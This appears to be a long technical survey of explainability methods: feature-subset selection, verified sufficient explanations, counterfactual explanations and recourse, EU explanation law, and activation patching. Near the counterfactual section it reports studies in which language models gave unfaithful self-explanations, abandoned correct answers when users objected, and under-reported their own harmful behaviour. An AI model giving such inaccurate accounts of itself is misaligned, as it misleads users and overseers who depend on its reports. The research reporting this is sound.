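| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

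Joint training can also miss features that determine which other features matter. In three artificial datasets, the outcome came from one of two formulas, depending on the sign of one feature. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. However, REAL-X was less selective. In one dataset, 10.7% of the features it chose were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

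Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but a network could also rely on regions that would mean nothing to a radiologist.

### Subsets that mean nothing to people

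Some image classifiers seem to need only a small part of an image to classify it confidently. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Starting from the full image, they repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough to keep the confidence at 99% or more.

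Given only a selected 5% of the pixels in each test image, one network classified 92.48% of the images correctly, compared with 92.52% for whole images and about 10% for randomly chosen pixels. Four people who saw 100 of these reduced images recognised only 19.2% on average, while people recognise about 94% of the originals. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network stayed at least 90% confident when given an average of 9% of the pixels. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were concentrated on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a street sign they were in the sky.

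Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on patterns that are real but meaningless to people. Their evidence is that new networks trained only on the reduced CIFAR-10 images did almost as well as networks trained on whole images. The one-pixel digits weaken this argument. The original network's predictions guided the choice of pixels, so their positions could reveal the class to a new network. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection against retraining tests in general.

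A network classified 94.8% of its own reduced images correctly, but a second network with the same design and a different random start got only 25.8% of them right. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many patterns and that each network learns different ones. The search may instead have exploited quirks in how one network responds to mostly blank images, as adversarial masks do.

If their conclusion is right, a smoothness penalty would hide the scattered pixels that a network uses and show a tidy region instead. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour what people expect to see can mislead users into thinking a model works as intended. An analyst who penalises irregular shapes should say so, and ideally also report what the search finds without the penalty.

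The researchers made the classifiers somewhat less dependent on tiny subsets. Averaging several networks increased both accuracy and the number of pixels needed. Hiding a random 20% of the pixels, both in training and in use, also increased the number needed. In one network, this reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%.

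### Searching over words

A word is usually either kept or hidden, whereas a pixel can be partly blurred, so a search over text has to choose among a huge number of separate subsets of words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared search methods on BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify texts. They measured sufficiency, which is how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the selected words (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, which is how much it loses when those words are missing (higher is better).

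The paper's own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random subsets. In each of the ten runs, it repeatedly tests a similar subset it has not yet tried and switches to it only if the measure improves. Every method in the comparison had the same budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model.

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which picks subsets at random and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, parallel local search scored 72.8 for comprehensiveness, compared with 55.8 for random search, 52.0 for LIME and 30.0 for a gradient-based search similar to Fong and Vedaldi's. The gradient-based search did worse than random search in all 20 main comparisons. On short texts, random search did almost as well as parallel local search, scoring 87.4 against 87.9.

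Hase and colleagues judged the search methods on the same measures that those methods directly optimised, so these results show which method optimises best. A better optimiser is also better at finding the model's quirks. The researchers argue that a model's response to inputs it never saw in training depends partly on accidents such as the random seed, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

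They therefore added a masked copy of every example to the training data, keeping between 5% and 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanations then often scored worse. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the model had been slightly more confident on the best subsets from random search than on the full text. After the new training, it was 15.4 points less confident on the best subsets than on the full text. Some of the earlier success had apparently come from the model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

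A developer can train a model this way from the start, but an auditor has to leave the model as it is.

### Subsets with a guarantee

So far, a subset has counted as sufficient if the result survives one particular replacement of the other features. Researchers in formal explainability use a stricter definition. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a subset as sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every change to the other features within a chosen distance ε.

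Suppose ε is 0.6 for the refused applicant, and the score is again 2·x1 + x3. If income stays at −1, the score can't rise above −0.9. If length of record stays at 0.5 and income varies, the score can't rise above −0.3. If both vary, the score can reach 0.3 and the bank would grant the loan. Holding either feature fixed therefore guarantees a refusal, so length of record alone can be a provably sufficient explanation, even though it counted in the applicant's favour. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the applicant would still be refused as long as length of record did not improve.

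The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tests them one at a time. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the prediction would stay the same if that feature could vary too. If it succeeds, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. For the applicant, the explanation is length of record if the algorithm tests income first, and income if it tests length of record first.

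Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, note that the order strongly affects the size of the explanation and the computing time. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to identify.

The algorithm always returns a subset from which no single feature can be dropped, but a different subset might be smaller. Even checking one subset is NP-complete for neural networks, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding the smallest subset is thought to be harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, because it requires finding a subset and ruling out every counterexample to it.

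The problem is much easier for neural additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that for these models, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest subset grows only in proportion to the number of features. The loan model, which is also additive, shows why. With ε equal to 1, income can raise the score by at most 2, length of record by 1 and rent by 0. The applicant is 1.5 below the threshold, so the analyst can free rent and length of record but must fix income. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that even for these models, the standard algorithm can stop at a larger subset than necessary.

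For ordinary networks, Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They construct the smaller network so that its range of possible outputs always contains that of the original, which means that a guarantee for the small network also holds for the large one. If a proof fails because the small network is too crude, they split some of the neurons again. The average time per image was:

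| Images | Original network | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

The explanations were also large. With a limit of 100 seconds, the faster method kept an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Carter and colleagues' subsets were much smaller because they needed to work with only one replacement. Bassan and colleagues tested the search procedure that produced those subsets on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and none of the subsets it found met the stricter definition. Anchors, a sampling method, met it for 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 25% of the digits.

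Two papers from March 2026 address the number of proofs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats them as related problems that differ only in which features are fixed, so a verifier can reuse what it learned from earlier ones. FAME frees many features at once. Features that can each vary safely alone may not be safe to vary together. For the applicant, with ε at 0.6, either income or length of record can vary safely, but not both. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could change the output and frees a group only if the limits add up to less than the available margin.

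The limits are cautious, so FAME may keep more features than necessary, and the researchers provide a way to measure the excess. FAME produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, but this network is still much smaller than a modern language model. Large images are also difficult. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on ImageNet, even networks trained to resist small changes may be provably safe only when a few pixels vary.

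### One mask for a whole dataset

The searches above explain one prediction at a time. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, instead learn one set of weights for all the cases in a table. They add a layer that multiplies each feature by its own weight before it reaches the trained network. All the weights start at 1. Training then adjusts them, with the network's parameters frozen, to reduce the prediction loss plus a penalty on the weights' size. The final weights are the importance scores, and unlike the weights of an ordinary mask, they can exceed 1.

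With squared error as the loss and a penalty of λ·(w1 + w2 + w3), the best weights for the loan model are 1 − λ/8 for income, 0 for rent and 1 − λ/2 for length of record, as long as λ is below 2. If λ is 0.4, income gets 0.95 and length of record 0.8. Without the penalty, all three weights would stay at 1, including the one for rent. The scores therefore measure how much of each feature's weight remains under the penalty, and the gaps between them depend on λ.

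Suwa and colleagues tested the layer on artificial data where they knew which features determined the outcome. When 2 of 50 features did, the layer always found both. When 30 of 100 did, 90.6% of the layer's top 30 were correct, compared with 96% to 99% for integrated gradients and the other methods that explain finished networks. The layer also improved the network's predictions on this dataset, so its weights may partly reflect how to correct the network rather than how the network works.

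On a liver cancer dataset with 22,284 features and only 48 samples, the layer's top 100 features were more consistent across parts of the data than those of the other methods. Their average overlap was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other method exceeded 0.26. The full rankings were much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.09 compared with about 0.6 for the other methods for finished networks. The layer was less stable on a breast cancer dataset with six classes, probably because one set of weights can't capture that different features matter for different classes. It is also unsuitable for images, where the same pixel can show part of a dog in one picture and sky in the next.

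## Counterfactual search: finding the nearest input with a different result

Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a different result. It can give a feature any value, whereas a mask can only keep or hide the values the input already has. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements to help them understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one in future, without the bank having to reveal how its model works. Advising people on what to change is the hardest of these aims, because a statement can be true of the model and still be bad advice.

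### The search

Wachter and colleagues keep the trained parameters fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In practice, the search runs as follows:

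1. Choose the desired output and the distance.
2. Start with random values for x′.
3. Use the kind of optimiser that trains neural networks to reduce the total by changing x′.
4. Increase λ and repeat step 3 until the output is close enough to y′.
5. Start again from other random values and keep the best result.

The restarts make the search less likely to miss the nearest input. They may also produce several counterfactuals, which the analyst can report together.

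For the refused applicant at (−1, −0.9, 0.5), suppose the desired score is 0 and the distance is the total change in standard deviations. With λ at 1, the best candidate raises income by 0.625, which brings the score to −0.25. With λ at 10, it raises income by 0.7375, which brings the score to −0.025. As λ grows, the income rise approaches 0.75 but never reaches it, so the bank would still refuse the best candidate at every λ. An analyst should therefore set the desired score slightly above the threshold.

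### Measuring distance

The choice of distance affects which changes the explanation gives the applicant. Euclidean distance squares each change, so several small changes produce a smaller distance than one large change of the same total. Total change counts both equally, so the search puts the whole change on the feature that adds most to the score per unit.

| What the search minimises | Income | Rent | Length of record |
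|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Total change | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total change, with income fixed | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |

All three rows bring the score to exactly 0. Wachter and colleagues prefer total change partly because a change to a single feature is easier to explain.

They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median. Without some such scaling, the answer depends on the units. Suppose the applicant needs either 15,000 dollars more income or 6 more years with the bank. An unscaled search would choose the 6 years because 6 is less than 15,000. If the standard deviations are 20,000 dollars and 4 years, dividing by them gives 0.75 for income and 1.5 for years, so the search would choose the income change instead.

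Wachter and colleagues show the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one black student, the answers were:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The student's real record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
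| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Total change, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so without scaling, a change to an impossible grade average added little to the distance. At first, the search also gave race meaningless values such as −0.3, so the researchers ran it once for each race and kept the nearer result.

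The change of race is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### Trees and solvers

A random forest has no useful gradient for the search to follow. FOCUS, a method by Lucic, Oosterhuis, Haned and de Rijke, provides one by replacing every split in the trees with a sigmoid. A split at an income of −0.25 becomes 1/(1 + e^(−s·(x1 + 0.25))), where s sets the steepness. At the applicant's income of −1, the slope of this curve is 0.30 if s is 2 but only 0.006 if s is 10. A steeper curve imitates the tree more closely but gives the search less to follow. Because the sigmoids only approximate the splits, the method tests its candidates on the original trees and keeps the nearest one that changes their prediction.

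*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model, the distance and any restrictions on the answer into logical formulas, then uses a solver instead of gradients to look for an input that satisfies them all. Unlike a gradient search, a solver can show that no noticeably nearer counterfactual exists, but its computing time can grow quickly with the size of the model.

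### Several answers at once

Several inputs are often tied for nearest. If the bank's score were x1 + x2 + x3, the applicant would score −1.4, and raising any one of the three features by 1.4 would get them the loan. The search would return one of these more or less arbitrarily. If the bank reports only one, it chooses which way of getting the loan the applicant learns about.

Wachter and colleagues accept that several varied counterfactuals are often more helpful than the nearest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's method, DiCE, searches for a set of counterfactuals together, rewarding them for being far apart as well as for being close to the original. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the reward for variety is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². In the original loan model, "raise income by 0.75" and "raise length of record by 1.5" are 2.25 apart and score 0.91, while two near-copies 0.1 apart score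 0.17. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give variety, because making a set more varied means including changes that are further from the original and so more demanding.

### Recourse

A person cannot act on a counterfactual that changes their age or race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu therefore search only over changes the person can make. The analyst lists which features can change, in which direction and by how much, and scores how difficult each change is. For a linear model, an integer-programming solver then finds the least difficult combination of changes that leads to a better decision, or proves that none exists.

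Suppose the loan applicant needs the money within a year. Length of record can rise by only one year, or 0.25 standard deviations, so income has to rise by 0.625 standard deviations, or 12,500 dollars. If the applicant can raise income by at most 0.5 standard deviations, the score can rise by at most 1.25, which is too little to change the result, and the applicant has no recourse.

Running the same calculation for every applicant is a useful way to audit the model, because it reveals patterns that separate counterfactuals would not. With these limits, no applicant with a score below −1.25 can get a loan within the year. These applicants make up about 58% of those the bank refuses.

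The effort a change takes is hard to quantify because it depends on the person. One measure Ustun and colleagues suggest is how many other people the applicant would overtake. Raising income from −1 to −0.25 moves the applicant up 24 percentile points, and raising length of record from 0.5 to 2 moves them up 29. The second change is twice as large in standard deviations but only slightly larger in percentiles.

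### Implausible applicants

The nearest counterfactual may describe someone who is very unlikely to exist. For example, the applicant with the very low income, at (−4, −3.6, 0.5), has a score of −7.5. The smallest total change that gives a different result raises income by 3.75 and leaves rent at −3.6. The typical rent at the new income is about −0.2, and the counterfactual rent is almost eight standard deviations below what people with that income pay. A random forest or a neural network might respond to such an applicant as unpredictably as it does to shuffled data. For image classifiers, the nearest image with a different label is usually an adversarial one.

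Analysts can forbid impossible values or accept only counterfactuals that resemble real data. They can also build the correlations into the distance, so that a change in an unusual direction counts as larger. For the original applicant, this last method gives (+0.6, +0.54, +0.3). The new record is more typical of the bank's customers, but it is bad advice, because the applicant would have to pay more rent, which has no effect on the score. Requiring plausibility therefore helps to keep the model's output meaningful, but does not ensure that a counterfactual is good advice.

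### Features that affect one another

Changing one feature in practice often changes others. Suppose again that the score is x1 + x2 + x3, and that people who earn one standard deviation more move somewhere with a rent 0.9 higher. The search returns an income increase of 1.4 for the applicant because it holds rent fixed. An increase of 0.74 would be enough, since the resulting rise in rent would add the rest. If raising one feature lowered another, the suggested increase would be too small.

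Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue on these grounds that advice should come from a search for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model of how the features affect each other, rather than from a search for the nearest input. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and an error in one entry does not change the others. If the bank mistyped the applicant's income, correcting it does not change the rent.

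This is a good defence for someone who wants to contest a decision, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do next. For advice, even a rough causal model is better than assuming that nothing else will change, which is itself a causal claim and often false.

### When the bank retrains

An applicant may need months to act on a counterfactual, and the bank may have a new model by then. Suppose the applicant raises income by 0.75, but the bank has stopped recording incomes and retrained its model, so the score is now 1.8·x2 + x3. If the rent is still −0.9, the new score is −1.12 and the bank refuses again. An applicant who had followed the Euclidean advice would score −0.82. One who had added 1.5 to their length of record would score 0.38 and get the loan.

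Smaller updates can also make the advice fail, because a nearest counterfactual lies on the threshold. If the weight on income rises from 2 to 2.05, an applicant who raised income by exactly 0.75 scores −0.0125. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed ROAR, which looks for a change that still works under the worst model within a chosen range. If each of the three weights can move by up to 0.1, income has to rise by 0.83 instead of 0.75. This small extra increase protects against routine updates, but it would not have helped when the bank dropped income altogether.

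The retrained model also shows how a counterfactual can encourage the wrong behaviour. The nearest counterfactual for the original applicant raises rent by 0.62. Someone who moved to a more expensive flat would get the loan but would be no more likely to repay it, because repayment depends on income and length of record. The counterfactual makes this fault in the model easy to see.

### Whether people learn from counterfactuals

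In a 2022 experiment, Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 volunteers some of a simple AI system's decisions and tested how well they could predict its other decisions. People given counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those given none, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations, which gave the reason for a decision without describing an alternative. Participants were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations than with the causal ones, and trusted them more. A bank that asked customers which explanations they liked would therefore learn little about which ones they understood.

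Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer tested whether people could act on counterfactuals, using a game in which players chose plants to feed to imaginary animals and then learned which choice would have worked better. Novices did better with the nearest counterfactuals than with ones that resembled the data, perhaps because smaller changes make it easier to see where the model's decision switches. The players didn't have to change anything in their own lives, so there is less evidence that counterfactuals help people who were refused loans to get them.

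### Edited texts

A text has no obvious list of features to adjust, and most small changes to its wording produce nonsense. Older methods swap important words one at a time, for example "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and test the model after each swap. Newer ones ask a language model to rewrite the text. (Researchers also use such pairs of texts to swap activations inside a network, which the next section covers.)

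Researchers can test an edit by running the model on the edited text to see whether its answer changes. They have to do this in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could influence the new one. A measure such as the number of edited words shows how close the two texts are, but it cannot show that no smaller edit would have changed the answer, since nobody can test every possible text.

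Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one changed answer may be chance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 answers to each prompt. In their system, CHIVE, one language model looks for odd behaviour in another and then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

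An investigation costs about one or two dollars. Edits can still mislead if they change several things at once, so Karvonen and colleagues use another language model to filter out those edits. They treat the measured change in behaviour as reliable, but not the investigating model's explanation for it.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

It would be simpler to ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used tables with two to four features, such as age and education, and collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of values, so they knew exactly where its decision switched and which counterfactual was nearest.

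When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models almost always gave one that worked, but it was usually far from the nearest. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when asked to make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, it chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. Such an answer doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to alter the result. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the data, the models found the nearest counterfactual 14.9% of the time.

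Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, at least in the stronger models, since o3 never made a mistake when it only had to compare distances. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the altered input. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits also stayed close to the original texts, but the researchers could not compare them with the smallest edit that would have worked, so the result does not contradict the one from 2025. Asking a model to name its reasons first made its edits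 smaller and more like what people would change, but less likely to work, so an edit that looks convincing is not necessarily a better explanation.

Counterfactuals can also test the explanations that models give in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed language models a decision made by one of 18 other models and asked them to predict that model's decision on a similar case. Seeing the model's explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed between 11% and 37% of their errors. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and justified this by a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people, it chose to swerve.

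The explanations were more useful than those of other models that had made the same decision, including stronger ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found evidence against this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with their behaviour. When they were asked the same about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. The models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

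Training models to predict their own behaviour has not settled whether they have self-knowledge either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edited prompts would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on the other's data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), however, found a form of self-knowledge. The training changed the models' behaviour, and their predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in the training data. Blandfort and Pawar, by contrast, found that their trained models partly described what they had been like before training.

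These experiments test different kinds of prediction, which may explain some of the disagreement. The disagreement matters less to someone who needs an explanation, because running the edited input takes little compute and shows the result directly. A counterfactual that a model proposes about itself is a reasonable first guess, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Counterfactuals in European law

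In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted the regulation differently, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that requires.

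According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. The Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

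The Court suggests counterfactuals as one way to explain a decision but does not require them. A single nearest counterfactual would probably not be enough. If the bank told the applicant only that income had to be 0.75 higher, the applicant would not learn that the bank had also used length of record. A list of the data used, with a counterfactual for each feature that could change the result, would come closer to what the Court describes.

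Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR provision, which concerns fully automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when an employee makes the final decision.

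It is less clear when people can start using this right. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The remaining provisions that it did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the rule defining which systems are high-risk is in section 1 of the postponed chapter, so a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027 and that a refused applicant can rely only on the GDPR until then.

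## Using the four methods inside a language model

The four methods also work on the parts inside a network. A language model passes every token through a series of layers, each with two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP block, made up of neurons, processes each token separately. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component outputs for a particular input. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so each component is connected to all later ones. A circuit is a small set of components or connections that produce a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study because it is small, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and about 32,500 connections.

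### Features, training examples and components

Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to features, to training examples and to components is one problem. In each case, the analyst wants a function that scores every part for its influence on f(x). Three research communities have developed similar techniques for this under different names:

| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
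|---|---|---|---|
| Direct removal or replacement | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Mask learning | Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | – | Subnetwork pruning |
| First derivatives | Gradients | Products of gradients | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | – |
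| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Zhang and colleagues see the empty cells as suggestions for new methods. They also discuss the opposing view that the three fields do better separately, since it is natural, for example, to compare component methods with network pruning and data methods with training data selection.

The table shows that the techniques can also be applied to components, but components differ from features, and this affects what the scores mean. An analyst can delete a word from a prompt or replace an applicant's income with the average, but a component has no natural absent value, because its activations mean something only to the later components that read them. Those later components also recompute their outputs after the change and may compensate for it, whereas changing the income in a loan application doesn't change the recorded rent. Researchers rarely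 retrain a language model without a component, so nearly all of these methods keep the parameters fixed.

### Choosing a replacement

Suppose the bank had built its loan model as a small network with two components. The first outputs 2·x1, the second outputs x3 + 5, and a final step adds the two outputs and subtracts 5. The score is still 2·x1 + x3. For the refused applicant, the first component outputs −2 and the second outputs 5.5.

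Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resample ablation takes it from another, randomly chosen input. Setting the second component to zero lowers the applicant's score from −1.5 to −7, while setting it to its average of 5 lowers the score only to −2. Across all applicants, the average squared change in the score is:

| Replacement | Income component | Length-of-record component |
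|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 26 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Resampled | 8 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes length of record look far more important than income, only because the final step expects a number near 5.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model needed these neurons to output roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular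 city.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why a bad replacement exaggerates a component's importance. Replacing an activation deletes what the component had computed about the input, and only this deletion shows what the component contributed. The replacement can also pass misleading information to the rest of the model, which the paper calls spoofing. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

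They therefore ask how well the model could have performed without the component. They replace the component's value with the same constant for every input, choosing the constant that gives the lowest average loss against the full model's own predictions. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input can't do better, because its loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and none of those is lower than the best constant's loss. If such a replacement gives a larger loss, the excess must come from spoofing. For the income component in the loan network, the best constant is 0 and gives a loss of 4, so half of the loss of 8 from resampling is spoofing.

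The mean is already optimal in that example because the final step only adds. In a real network, the mean may be a value that the component never outputs, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, with the model's parameters frozen. They tested this on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounted for most of the loss measured with the older methods.

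Replacing a component's output with the best constant can still hide part of what the component does. Every answer in the IOI task is a name, so a constant tuned on this task can give the later layers the information that the answer is a name. A component that supplied only this information would then seem unimportant. Optimal ablation measures how much a component helps the model distinguish the prompts in a dataset, and Yavuz's 12 neurons would probably score close to zero.

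### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching takes the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, which is a minimally changed version of the original. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the changed prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give one component its activation from the changed prompt. Let all later components recompute.
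4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the answer to the changed prompt.

The usual measure is the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising puts an activation from the changed run into the original run, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising does the reverse, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

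For the refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.75. The income component then outputs −0.5 instead of −2, and patching this value into the original run raises the score to 0, so the bank grants the loan. Patching the other component does nothing, because it outputs 5.5 for both records. If the analyst instead raises length of record by 1.5, the result reverses and the income component appears irrelevant. Patching a component can change the score only if the component's activation differs between the two inputs.

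The changed prompt therefore determines what the analyst can find. In the IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer but leaves every activation before that word the same, so patching cannot find the heads that read the first two names. Li and Janson replace all the names with random ones, which does test those heads. In another common task, the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Changing the first year to 1801 shows how the model avoids years that are too early, but not how it identifies the century.

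The wording of the original prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across 4 tasks and 3 models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs of IOI variants, each variant's circuit failed on the other variant in all three models. A circuit for "the IOI task" may therefore apply only to the sentence templates the researchers used.

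Patching can also disrupt an answer without transferring the intended information. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps. For example, the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can reach the answer, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first-step question made the model's answer begin with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases across three models, while patching random neurons never changed the preferred answer. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the typical preference for the right answer. Much of the effect was therefore general disruption, so Yavuz does not conclude that these neurons specifically encode the intermediate name.

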